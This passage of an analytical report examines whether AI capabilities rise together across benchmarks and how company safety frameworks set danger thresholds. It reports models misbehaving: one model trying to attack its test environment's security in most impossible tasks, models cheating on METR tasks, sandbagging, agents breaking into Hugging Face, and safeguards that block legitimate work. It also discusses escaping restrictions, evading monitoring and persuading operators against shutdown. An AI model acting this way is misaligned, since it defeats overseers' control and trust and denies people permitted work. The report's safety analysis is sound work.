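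METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks that would stop progress over the following twelve months, though it isn't confident of this and changed its mind several times during the assessment. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in its *Technical primer* that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. Research ability therefore seems to help increase itself, but nobody has shown that the increases are proportionate. Cunningham and colleagues made their estimate before METR published its assessment, and they found no public data on how much computing power companies use to run AI models for research.

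### What else would grow

Even a strong feedback loop in AI research might improve only the abilities it uses, a possibility Chalmers calls a correlation obstacle. Cunningham and colleagues describe the same problem in economic terms. They distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to find better algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. The condition for self-sustaining growth includes only the narrow ones. Algorithms could improve faster and faster while broad capabilities grew at an ordinary pace, for instance because companies lacked the data to train them.

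The growth might also come in spurts. AI helps most with work that is easy to check, such as making existing code run faster, and some of that work leaves little room for improvement. If the low-level routines that run on AI chips are already at 50% of their possible efficiency, that efficiency can at most double. After that, progress depends on the parts of research where AI helps less, such as designing new kinds of model, until AI gets better at those too.

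METR's measure has a similar limit, since it mostly covers well-defined tasks with clear answers. The loss of control that people worry about depends partly on other abilities, such as predicting how operators will react or persuading them. An engineer can find out within minutes whether a change makes a program faster, but it is much harder to test whether a model has become better at long-term political strategy. An AI that does research and could build almost anything it could test might therefore improve quickly at programming but slowly at political strategy.

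## Checking whether capabilities rise together

An argument about separate capabilities needs evidence that progress in useful skills also brings dangerous ones. Companies mostly train AI systems to do useful things, like writing software and answering scientific questions. But the premise about control requires a system that can also mislead people and plan around their attempts to switch it off. If the useful skills could improve for years without the dangerous ones (Chalmers's correlation obstacle), progress in programming would be weak evidence about danger.

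Krakovna expects the two kinds of skill to improve together. Her list of general capabilities includes long-term planning, scientific research, manipulation and deception. She accepts that a developer could achieve each one separately, but thinks their development is correlated because they all probably increase with scale (larger models trained on more data with more computing power). Researchers have since collected considerable evidence about part of this claim.

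### Why would anyone build a system that can deceive?

A reader of Krakovna's proposal pointed out that talking about capabilities invites people to ask why anyone would build an AI that is good at deception. If deception is a separate capability, leaving it out seems safer. This question was easy to miss when people talked about "intelligence", because they don't usually imagine building an intelligent machine with part of its intelligence missing.

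Several companies say they want AI that is highly capable at everything, so they won't deliberately leave out the ability to deceive. That doesn't tell us whether they could leave it out if a government told them to.

Deception uses the same skills as work that customers pay for. To mislead a buyer about a used car, a seller has to work out what the buyer believes, predict how they will react to different statements, and choose words that will produce a particular belief. A good teacher does the same things to give a pupil a true belief. So a company that trains a model to teach, negotiate or handle complaints is training most of what deception requires, even if it doesn't want a deceptive model. Another participant in the discussion compares this to chess, where it would be unsurprising for a program trained only to win to learn to use feints.

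This answer is about ability, so it doesn't show that a system would choose to deceive anyone. It also applies to some dangerous capabilities better than others. It's hard to imagine a good teacher who can't predict what a pupil will believe, but a model could teach very well without knowing how to make a nerve agent, and its developer could try to keep that knowledge out of the training data. So we have more reason to expect a useful skill to bring a dangerous one when the two depend on mostly the same abilities.

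### Measuring how much tests have in common

Psychologists have studied a similar question about people since 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He suggested that a single variable, the general factor, accounted for this. Researchers now apply his method, factor analysis, to AI models, using their scores on benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) in place of people's scores on mental tests.

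The researchers start with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each test. They rescale each column to have an average of 0 and a variance, a measure of spread, of 1. Then they calculate the correlation between each pair of tests. A correlation of 1 means the scores on two tests rise and fall exactly in step, and 0 means they have no such relation. Finally, they look for the weighted combination of tests that captures the most variation between models, which is called the first principal component.

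Suppose ten tests all correlate with one another at 0.73. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) cites 0.73 as the average correlation that David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found in 2024 for 591 language models on twelve tests.

1. Each test has a variance of 1, so the ten tests have a total variance of 10.
2. All the correlations are equal, so the best combination gives every test the same weight.
3. The variance of this combination is 1 + 9 × 0.73 = 7.57. The 1 comes from a test's own variance, and the rest comes from its correlations with the other nine.
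4. The first component therefore holds 7.57/10, or about 76%, of the variance.

The first component would account for 10% of the variance, the same share as any single test, if the tests were uncorrelated, and 100% if they were perfectly correlated.

A component also includes some of what is specific to each test, such as lucky guesses. A factor, in the strict sense, includes only what the tests share, which is 73% of the total in this example. Studies that use different methods can therefore report slightly different figures for the same scores.

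A share of 76% leaves room for many exceptions. If scores follow a bell curve and two tests have a correlation of 0.73, the model that does better on one test also does better on the other in only about three out of four randomly chosen pairs of models.

Researchers also have to decide how many components to keep, because even random numbers produce a largest component by chance. The usual check, parallel analysis, generates many random tables of the same size and keeps a component only if it is larger than the matching component in nearly all of them.

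### Four studies from 2026

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 language models on ten widely used benchmarks. The scores came from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models. Parallel analysis kept one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark was strongly related to it.

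Zhu used scores that the same company had published by July 2026. Ninety-six entries had results on all twelve benchmarks, though some entries were the same model at different settings. The first component explained 79.4% of the variance. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid work, such as professional assignments and command-line tasks. Scores on these four correlated with scores on the academic benchmarks almost as strongly as with one another. This correlation matters for the argument about risk because it connects doing well in exams with getting things done.

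*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) covers a much wider range of tests, with 65 models given 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. One component explained almost 70% of the variance, and up to three components were larger than chance would produce. The main analysis left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

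They also showed that the shared component helps predict a model's scores. Using a new model's answers to 16 well-chosen questions, their method predicted its scores on 112 other tasks with an average error of less than 7 percentage points. This would hardly be possible if each task needed an unrelated ability.

The highest figure comes from *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), by David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute. The first component accounts for 90% of the variance among 19 models on five benchmarks. The benchmarks cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. Krakauer gives 40–60% as the typical figure for people.

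| Study | Models | Tests | Variance in the first component or factor | Components or factors larger than chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% | 1 |
| Zhu | 96 (some repeated at other settings) | 12 | 79.4% | 1 |
| Krumdick and colleagues | 65 | 163 | almost 70% | up to 3 |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% | 1 |

All four studies found a large shared component, but two of them aren't independent of each other because they use scores from the same company, and Krakauer's sample is small.

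Researchers agree less about how many further factors there are. In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. Zhu also cites a 2026 study by Aviya Maimon and colleagues that found eight, using 60 models, 44 benchmarks and a different rule for what counts as a factor. So whether a study concludes that AI has one general ability or eight abilities may depend partly on the rule the researchers chose.

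### How one factor can miss a real difference

Zhu ran two tests of whether the four benchmarks that imitate paid work measure anything the other benchmarks don't, and got opposite results.

The structural test was whether these benchmarks formed a factor of their own. They didn't, by the rule Zhu had fixed in advance. With 96 entries, random data can produce a second component that explains as much as 1.57 tests' worth of variance, and the real one explained only 0.91.

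For the predictive test, Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and tried to predict its scores from the other eleven. A simple average of the others explained 77% of the variance in the hidden work benchmarks. Replacing the average with three separate factors raised this to 81%. The gain was small but too consistent to attribute to chance.

The tests disagree because they set different standards. A second ability has to be fairly large to stand out from random noise in 96 entries, but a much smaller one can still improve a forecast. Similarly, the season explains most of the difference in temperature between one day and another, but a forecaster who also knows the wind direction can predict the temperature a little better.

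The gain in Zhu's predictions appeared only with linear methods, which fitted the data best, and reversed with methods based on decision trees. Because the extra factors also improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks, they show that a single score leaves something out, but not that paid work needs a separate ability. A structural test could easily miss a difference this small between models in a dangerous skill.

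### What fell in Krakauer's "fall"

Newer models scored higher on Krakauer's general component, but this component now explains a smaller share of the differences between models. His title refers to that smaller share, not to a decline in the general ability of AI systems.

He grouped the models by release date. Among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, the first component explained 92% of the variance on the five benchmarks. Among seven released between April and September 2024, it explained 77%. For four later models, it explained 64% on the only four benchmarks he could use, but four models are too few for parallel analysis. He attributes the decline to AI companies first following the same approach of larger models and more data, then beginning to specialise, for instance in long chains of reasoning or tool use.

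This may be right, but seven models per period is very little evidence. Part of the fall could come from tests that had become too easy. Once most models score above 90%, the few points separating them may be mostly noise, and noise lowers correlations. Krakauer himself warns that such tests become useless for factor analysis.

He also argues that models that specialise gain one ability but lose some of another. When he removed the general component from the scores, seven of the ten correlations between tests became negative, with an average of −0.24.

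However, removing a general component makes correlations negative even when there are no trade-offs. If we subtract a model's average from each of its five scores, the remainders add up to zero, so a model above its own average on some tests has to be below it on others. For five equally related tests, the remainders have an average correlation of −1/4, which is almost exactly what Krakauer found.

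With the general component removed, competition mathematics and graduate-level science had a correlation of +0.59, while school arithmetic and graduate-level science had one of −0.80. Some models seem relatively better at hard reasoning and others at routine calculation, but these correlations don't show that training a model in one makes it worse at the other.

### Model size, release date and the choice of tests

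A general factor could simply reflect differences in model size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined this with 4,395 models and 19 sets of reasoning problems. One factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tests shared, and larger models tended to score higher on it. When Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicted, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48. By the formula above, this would reduce the first component from about 66% of the variance to about 51%. So size explains some, but far from all, of what the tests have in common.

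Kearns goes further and calls the general factor illusory. In his preferred analysis, which includes model size, three factors replace the single large one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. But he reports almost the same split, 41%, 37% and 14%, from an analysis that leaves size out and only rescales the scores. So the rescaling, not model size, seems to have split the large factor.

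Companies rarely publish the size of their leading models, so Zhu used release date instead. Release date can create a correlation between otherwise unrelated skills. Here are six imaginary models as an example.

| Released | Model | Programming | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | A1 | 20 | 30 |
| 2024 | A2 | 30 | 20 |
| 2025 | B1 | 50 | 60 |
| 2025 | B2 | 60 | 50 |
| 2026 | C1 | 80 | 90 |
| 2026 | C2 | 90 | 80 |

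Across all six models, the correlation between programming and persuasion is 0.92. But in every year, the better programmer is worse at persuasion.

Real models aren't this extreme. When Zhu removed the effect of release date, the first factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The size of this fall is very uncertain, and the data are compatible with no fall. A similar adjustment reduced the first component's share in Krakauer's analysis from 90% to 77%. So even among models of the same age, the ones that are better at some tests tend to be better at others.

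The part of the correlation that release date explains is still useful for forecasting. Models have become more persuasive and better at programming every year, and whatever the reason, that is evidence about whether next year's models will improve at both.

What anyone can do about both skills rising together depends on the cause. A company could stop working on persuasion if the skills rise because companies work on each of them separately. But if both rise because of the same larger models and broader training data, it couldn't easily have one without the other. Correlations alone can't show which explanation is right, which was also the reader's question to Krakovna. As Zhu explains, release date is a proxy for everything that comes with newer models.

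The choice of tests also affects the result. Ten arithmetic tests would produce a strong general factor, but it would reflect only arithmetic ability. The four studies cover much more than arithmetic, though many of their tests are short tasks with clear right answers. Krumdick and colleagues acknowledge that long conversations, planning over many steps and complex tool use may need abilities that their questions don't measure well. The premise about control depends on abilities like these.

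### Differences between models and causes inside one

A general factor describes how models differ from one another. It doesn't show that each model has a single ability that produces all its scores, or that improving one skill will improve the rest. For example, taller people tend to weigh more, but gaining weight doesn't make a person taller.

Psychologists have argued about this for over a century. Krakauer distinguishes psychometric *g*, a statistical pattern in test scores, from psychological *g*, a single capacity supposed to cause it. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that the pattern could arise without such a capacity if each test drew on many small abilities and different tests shared some of them. In another theory, separate abilities help one another grow, much as better reading helps someone learn history.

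Language models' scores could also rise together because most models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, because most have similar designs, or because companies try to improve their scores on the same well-known benchmarks. Krakauer sees some evidence of a shared mechanism, because the general component also appears among models released within a few months of each other. But those models also share much of their training data, so this doesn't settle the question.

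An experiment would provide better evidence. Researchers could train a copy of a model further on programming alone, then test whether the copy had also become more persuasive. The studies described here compare finished models instead, and Kearns says his results give no basis for claims about causes.

Krakovna's expectation doesn't depend on psychological *g*. If larger models trained on more text become better at both science and deception, the danger is the same whether one general ability improved or a thousand small ones did. But the cause would matter to a company that planned to train a model only in science and hoped it wouldn't learn to deceive.

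### Superhuman at one task and poor at another

A model's capabilities can be very uneven even when test scores are perfectly correlated. Factor analysis starts by setting the average of every test to 0, which removes all information about whether the scores are high or low by human standards. We can see this with three imaginary models.

| | Mathematics | Reading diagrams |
|---|---|---|
| Early model | 90 | 10 |
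| Later model | 94 | 12 |
| Latest model | 98 | 14 |
| Typical person | 60 | 70 |

Across the models, scores on the two tests have a correlation of exactly 1, so a single component accounts for all the variance. Yet every model is far better than the typical person at mathematics and far worse at reading diagrams. If the pattern continued, a model that scored 100 in mathematics would score only 15 in reading diagrams. Knowing that capabilities rise together therefore doesn't tell us when a particular capability will become dangerous.

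Haznitrama and colleagues found a real example in the same study that reported the strong general factor. They adapted a psychological test in which the player searches a set of boxes for hidden tokens and tries not to open any box needlessly. GPT-5 scored 0.631 out of 1 when it had only a picture of the boxes, and 0.989 when it also had a description in words that added no new information. Eleven people averaged between about 0.88 and 0.96 on the picture versions, even though they had to remember their moves and the models had a full record of theirs.

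Newer models have replaced the ones in this study, so this weakness may have shrunk or disappeared. The study still shows that a general factor can exist alongside large gaps. Its models' scores on a set of picture puzzles had almost no correlation (0.09) with their average on standard benchmarks, though the study tested at most ten models.

### One index and two leaders

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI publishes, is useful because scores on different tests tend to rise together. Anson Ho and colleagues built a scale of this kind in 2025 by combining 38 benchmarks and 179 models. The basic idea is to give each model one ability and each test a difficulty, so that researchers can compare models that took different tests. A common formula for the chance that a model answers correctly is

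p = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − δ)))

- θ is the model's ability.
- δ is the difficulty of the question.
- α measures how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones.

Suppose Model R has an ability of 2, Model S has an ability of 1.5, and α is 1. On questions with a difficulty of 1.5, R gets 62% right and S gets 50%. On questions with a difficulty of 3, R gets 27% and S gets 18%. R is ahead at every level of difficulty because the formula cannot represent a kind of question that S is better at. Under the formula, S can beat R on a test only by chance.

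Models can rank differently on different tests, as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 did in September 2026. Epoch AI's page on Astra put it at the top of the index with a score of 167. But OpenAI's own announcement of Astra that month gave it 57.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, while Claude Fable 5.1 had 65.0%. A difference in how the two models used tools could explain part of the gap, and later models may have changed both rankings.

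Rankings are more likely to change from test to test among the leading models than in a sample that runs from the weakest to the strongest. A very old model scores lower than a new one on almost everything. When two models have nearly the same general ability, their particular strengths determine which one scores higher on each test.

Krumdick and colleagues allow for this by scoring each model on several abilities and letting each question depend on those abilities to different degrees. With enough questions, their version predicted scores on new tasks better than the version with one ability. But a model scored on several abilities no longer has a single rank, so the better description is closer to a capability profile.

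### Dangerous skills that the tests leave out

The studies give good evidence that many useful skills rise together, but Krakovna's claim also covers manipulation and deception, which the studies' benchmarks hardly test. Kearns notes that his problems do not assess safety. Extending the pattern to dangerous skills is therefore a guess, though more reasonable for some skills than others.

Hacking seems likely to follow the general pattern, because it uses programming and command-line work, and models that are good at these tend to do well on academic tests too. There is less evidence about handling people. The closest test in Zhu's collection is τ²-Bench, in which a model acts as a conversational agent. Its scores rose with all the others, but when Zhu grouped the tests by similarity, it was separate from the other three work benchmarks. The estimates for τ²-Bench are imprecise, and holding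 a helpful conversation differs from manipulating someone. Still, the result is some reason to be cautious about assuming that a model's skill with people keeps pace with its programming.

Researchers could check the guess with a method that Zhu proposes for any new benchmark. For example, they could add a test of persuasion to an existing set of tests and remove the effect of release date from all the scores. They would then check whether persuasion formed a factor of its own and how well the other tests predicted it. If they predicted it well, rising scores in science and programming would give early warning of more persuasive models. Otherwise, a model could become much more persuasive without any unusual change in its other scores, and only a direct test of persuasion would reveal it.

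## Setting a danger threshold for each capability

Several AI companies already test their models directly for dangerous skills and have committed to acting on the results. Anthropic describes the principle behind its policy as if-then commitments. If a model reaches a certain level of ability, called a capability threshold, the company should bring in stricter safeguards. One example is biological knowledge that could help someone create a weapon. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023 and OpenAI followed in December. Google DeepMind has a similar policy, the Frontier Safety Framework, and calls its thresholds "Critical Capability Levels".

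Developers can apply these policies without deciding whether a system is generally intelligent. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) opens by mentioning artificial general intelligence as part of the company's mission, but none of the framework's thresholds depends on whether a model is generally intelligent.

### From a harm to a safeguard

OpenAI considers only harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, then asks which capabilities could lead to them. A capability must meet five criteria to make the list. It must have a plausible route to the harm, and it must be measurable. The harm must be on that scale, one that nobody could cause in the same way with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI decided that three capabilities meet all five criteria, and gave each of them two thresholds.

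| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction |
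| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career assistant would have in 2024 | Does research at a superhuman level, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

OpenAI then chooses automated tests for every model the policy covers and decides beforehand which scores would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. If the results are unclear, it can order slower and more expensive checks, such as laboratory studies or attempts by human experts to get dangerous help out of the model. OpenAI runs these tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, because the tests are meant to show what a determined attacker could get from it, and attackers look for ways around refusals.

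Setting a level takes more judgement. The High level for biology depends on "meaningful" help, which OpenAI doesn't quantify, though it does specify that the help should be compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Suppose 2% of people with basic training could have created a certain weapon with those tools, and each new model raises the share by 3 percentage points. If OpenAI compared each model only with the one before, none would seem to add much, but comparing the fifth model with the 2021 tools would show that the share had risen from 2% to 17%.

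A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level needs them even during development. OpenAI plans separately for malicious users and for misaligned models that cause harm themselves. Refusals and account checks help against malicious users. To guard against misaligned models, OpenAI relies on training them to follow instructions, monitoring what they do and limiting what they can access. A committee of OpenAI's leaders reviews the evidence, and top management makes the final decision.

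Two of the three capabilities correspond to premises in the argument about losing control. OpenAI tracks self-improvement because AI research might speed up until people can no longer oversee it. Reaching the Critical level would require a fivefold speed-up, well above the doubling that METR estimated at Anthropic. OpenAI tracks hacking partly because a model that could break out of its restrictions might prevent the company from managing any other risk. Carlsmith's list of tasks that bring power is much longer and also includes persuasion and political strategy.

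### Astra reaches the Critical level

OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026. Six months later, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring the model's reasoning wherever it acted as an agent.

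OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gave the final classification on 1 September. The first evidence came from ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Astra scored 100%, but it might have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public between June and August, all in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. Astra succeeded much more often than the older GPT-5.6 Sol while writing far less text. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

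Human experts then had Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system. It built an attack that took over the computer when the browser opened a single file. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

This is strong evidence that Astra is very good at hacking, but the Critical threshold requires success against "many" systems, and *Path to Astra* describes only a few in any detail. OpenAI says it based its conclusion on the whole investigation. OpenAI also summarises the threshold a little loosely. The framework requires Astra to work "without human intervention", while the summary says that no person guides each step, which would still be true if someone picked the target and set up the tools.

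Reaching the threshold required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Most of the delay came before the classification. OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks in the summer, after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra wasn't involved. OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August, classified Astra four days later and, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), released it on 3 September. Acting while the level was still uncertain seems right, since waiting for proof would let development continue during the riskiest weeks.

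It is harder to judge whether the safeguards were good enough. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber work, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker with an independent 8.5% chance of success on each try would succeed at least once in ten tries about 59% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other defences, including monitors that can stop a task and closer checks on risky accounts. But the calculation shows why a refusal rate alone can't establish that the safeguards are good enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, objects that OpenAI doesn't say how sure it has to be that safeguards work, so the framework isn't much of a commitment.

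Other tests looked at what Astra tends to do. OpenAI gave models extremely hard or impossible hacking tasks and left open a way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests that imitated the original environment, and Astra never did. That is encouraging, though a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. The result doesn't lower Astra's capability level, because it concerns Astra's goals, and a model rated Critical at hacking can still be well behaved.

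In the 2025 framework, OpenAI also says it expects to update the text before any model becomes Critical. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a rewrite was under way. In late October, *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (Help Net Security, 2026) still took its definition from the April 2025 version. By then Terra, a much cheaper model, had also become Critical for cybersecurity. It costs a dollar per million tokens (chunks of text) that it reads, and OpenAI recommends other models for the hardest programming, so a model can reach a danger level in one domain without being the best overall.

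### Known weapons and novel ones

Anthropic has separate thresholds for help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and help with novel ones (CB-2). In its September 2026 system card, the safety documentation it publishes with a model, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

Setting a threshold for each capability is more informative than giving a single score. Explaining how to make a known weapon mostly takes existing knowledge and the patience to correct a beginner's mistakes, while designing a new one takes original research. A model could be excellent at explaining and poor at designing, and the two call for different precautions because many more people have a beginner's training than an expert's.

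However, the result depends on where Anthropic sets the threshold. Anthropic revised the threshold for novel weapons on 26 May 2026, saying that the new version better tracked the threat it was worried about. Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the change weakened the policy. A model used to meet the threshold if it could significantly help threat actors, but now it has to "functionally substitute for scarce human expertise" of the kind that only world-leading specialists have.

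Suppose a model lets a competent team work three times as fast but can't replace the brilliant virologist the team lacks. It would probably meet the old description but not the new one. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is wrong to assume that missing expertise is the only obstacle that matters. If he is right, a finding that a model is "not CB-2" is less reassuring than it was before May, even if the model's abilities haven't changed.

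Anthropic also separates a model's capability from what users can get out of it. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model released in two forms. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. An instruction like "keep the model below the danger level" would leave out this option, because the underlying model keeps its skills and the company restricts who can use them.

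Since early 2026, Anthropic has put less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall assessments of risk. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports this change in version 3.0 of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The policy still pairs capability thresholds with safeguards, in a table of recommendations for the whole industry. An overall assessment can include evidence that a threshold leaves out, but it is harder for an outsider to say that a company's assessment is wrong.

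### A network attack in 32 steps

Most thresholds concern a whole job, like carrying out an attack, but many tests measure only one part of it, like exploiting one flaw. The UK's AISI comes closer to testing the whole job with a simulated computer network, known as a network range, in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. It tested leading models on this range in April and May 2026. AISI scores each model on how far it gets, so testers can see progress long before any model completes the attack.

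The number of steps matters because the chances of success at each step multiply. If a model gets one attempt, has the same chance of success at every step and must stop when it fails, its chance of completing the task is the per-step chance raised to the power of the number of steps.

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
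| 99% | 72% |

A model that improves from 90% to 99% on single steps looks only slightly better on a test of separate skills, but it goes from nearly always failing the complete attack to usually succeeding. A company that tested only the separate skills might therefore notice the danger late. Real models can retry a failed step or look for another route, so these figures don't predict their scores, and this makes the gap between the two kinds of test harder to estimate.

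A range also requires several skills at once, because a model has to explore the network, remember what it has found and choose its next target. The range is still a simulation, so the result doesn't establish what the same model could do against a network with people defending it.

### Where a single number comes back

Although these policies name separate capabilities, companies and lawmakers still often compare models overall, mostly because testing every model thoroughly in every domain is slow. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model "does not advance the capability frontier" beyond the company's best one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 similarly notes that the model is not more capable overall than Fable 5, which Anthropic had already judged to pose very low alignment risk.

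This shortcut works fairly well when capabilities rise together, as they mostly do on standard tests. It fails when a model is weaker on average but stronger at one dangerous task. Anthropic still tests Opus models in particular domains, which is the right precaution.

The European Union's AI Act openly relies on a single number. It places extra duties on general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3 defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The definition doesn't specify a task or a harm, and the standard rises whenever a more capable model appears. Article 51 presumes that a model has such capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A regulator can check this number without testing the model, and the developer can estimate it before training starts.

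But the amount of computation used to build a model doesn't measure what the model can do. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability to a quarter, a developer can use 2.5 × 10²⁴ calculations to build a model as capable as one that once took 10²⁵, and the new model falls below the legal threshold. The Act partly allows for this, since regulators can also classify a model on other grounds. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with such laws, uses legal compute thresholds, but OpenAI notes that its own Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on them.

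In November 2026, OpenAI proposed its own single number for comparing models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that companies should use log-perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next, so a perfect predictor would score 0. On OpenAI's main dataset, which is the company's own computer code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and a recent model about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the recent model.

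Pachocki reports that the model at 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, even though the improvement in score looks small. Nobody knew in advance that this would happen at that score. He expects more surprises between 0.70 and 0.68, and warns that OpenAI may not be testing for the capabilities that appear. Such surprises are the best reason for a general measure, because a drop in perplexity can serve as a warning even when nobody knows what has changed, whereas a list of thresholds covers only the dangers someone has thought of.

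A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and proposed limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. This again puts intelligence on a single scale. Perplexity compares one model with another, but to measure how far a model exceeds people, OpenAI would also have to show what a given score means for the things people do.

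Pachocki lists most of the other problems himself. Companies use different data, so their scores aren't comparable. Step-by-step reasoning makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity. Text is never fully predictable, so the lowest possible score is above zero, but nobody knows what it is. As models approach that minimum, smaller improvements in score will correspond to larger jumps in ability. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* adds an objection from Google DeepMind researchers that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate, and notes that Pachocki proposed no actual limit.

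Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure among others. He quotes a commenter from METR who isn't sure that it is right for setting limits but thinks it is much better than compute alone, because so much progress comes from using compute more efficiently. Perplexity seems most useful as an alarm. A sharp fall could oblige a company to test the model for new dangers before using it, and the test results could then determine the safeguards.

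Even a number based on real tasks can depend heavily on how researchers score them. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it found that the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts where the model cheated, passing by exploiting the test instead of doing the task. The figure is lower if those attempts count as failures and higher if they count as successes. If a law had set a threshold at 40 hours, the scoring rule would have determined whether it applied to the model.

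Neither rule is obviously correct. An employer who wants the task done should count cheating as failure, but someone worried about control might reasonably treat a clever way around the test as a sign of dangerous ability.

Lewis (2026) argues more broadly in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size. This is a problem for claims that progress is speeding up, as it was for the claim of runaway growth. Thresholds mostly avoid the problem, because a company only has to know whether a model has passed a level, not by how much.

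### Dangers that thresholds miss

A test can easily understate what a model can do, because users may find better instructions after release or connect the model to better tools. OpenAI therefore treats any one set of results as a lower bound. If a model does badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, OpenAI plans either to find a test that overcomes this or to assume a cautiously high score. Caution also has drawbacks. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports the company's warning that Astra's safeguards may block legitimate work, including some unrelated to security.

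Harms that nobody listed are a more basic problem, because no amount of careful testing will reveal them. OpenAI's five criteria exclude even some dangers that people have thought of. OpenAI doesn't fully track nuclear weapons, partly because much of the necessary information is classified. The requirement that harm be immediate or irreversible leaves out damage that builds up slowly and could be repaired at any point, even if nobody ever repairs it.

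Persuasion is the most important omission for the argument about control. OpenAI's first framework had a Critical level for content that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. OpenAI dropped the category in the 2025 version, saying that the risks don't fit its definition of severe harm and that many of them need solutions from society as a whole. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agrees that society has to respond but doesn't think this excuses OpenAI from tracking the danger. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Of the two policies, only Google DeepMind's includes a test for something close to a model's ability to talk its operators out of switching it off.

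Finally, some skills are dangerous mainly in combination. A model that can break through computer security but loses track of a plan after ten minutes still needs a person to direct it, and one that can work alone for weeks but can't hack might be easy to contain. A model with both skills could get past the monitoring that OpenAI uses to manage every other risk. OpenAI recognises this pair, and asks for a special report on misalignment safeguards when a model that can act alone for long periods also reaches High or Critical in a tracked domain.

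Nobody can check every combination this way. OpenAI's 2025 framework lists eight capabilities, three that OpenAI tracks closely and five that it is still studying. Those eight form 28 pairs and 56 groups of three. A model could also fall just short of every threshold and still be dangerous because its skills support one another. Tests of whole jobs, such as AISI's network range, help because they measure several skills together, but they cover only the jobs that someone has thought to test.

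### Claims that someone can check

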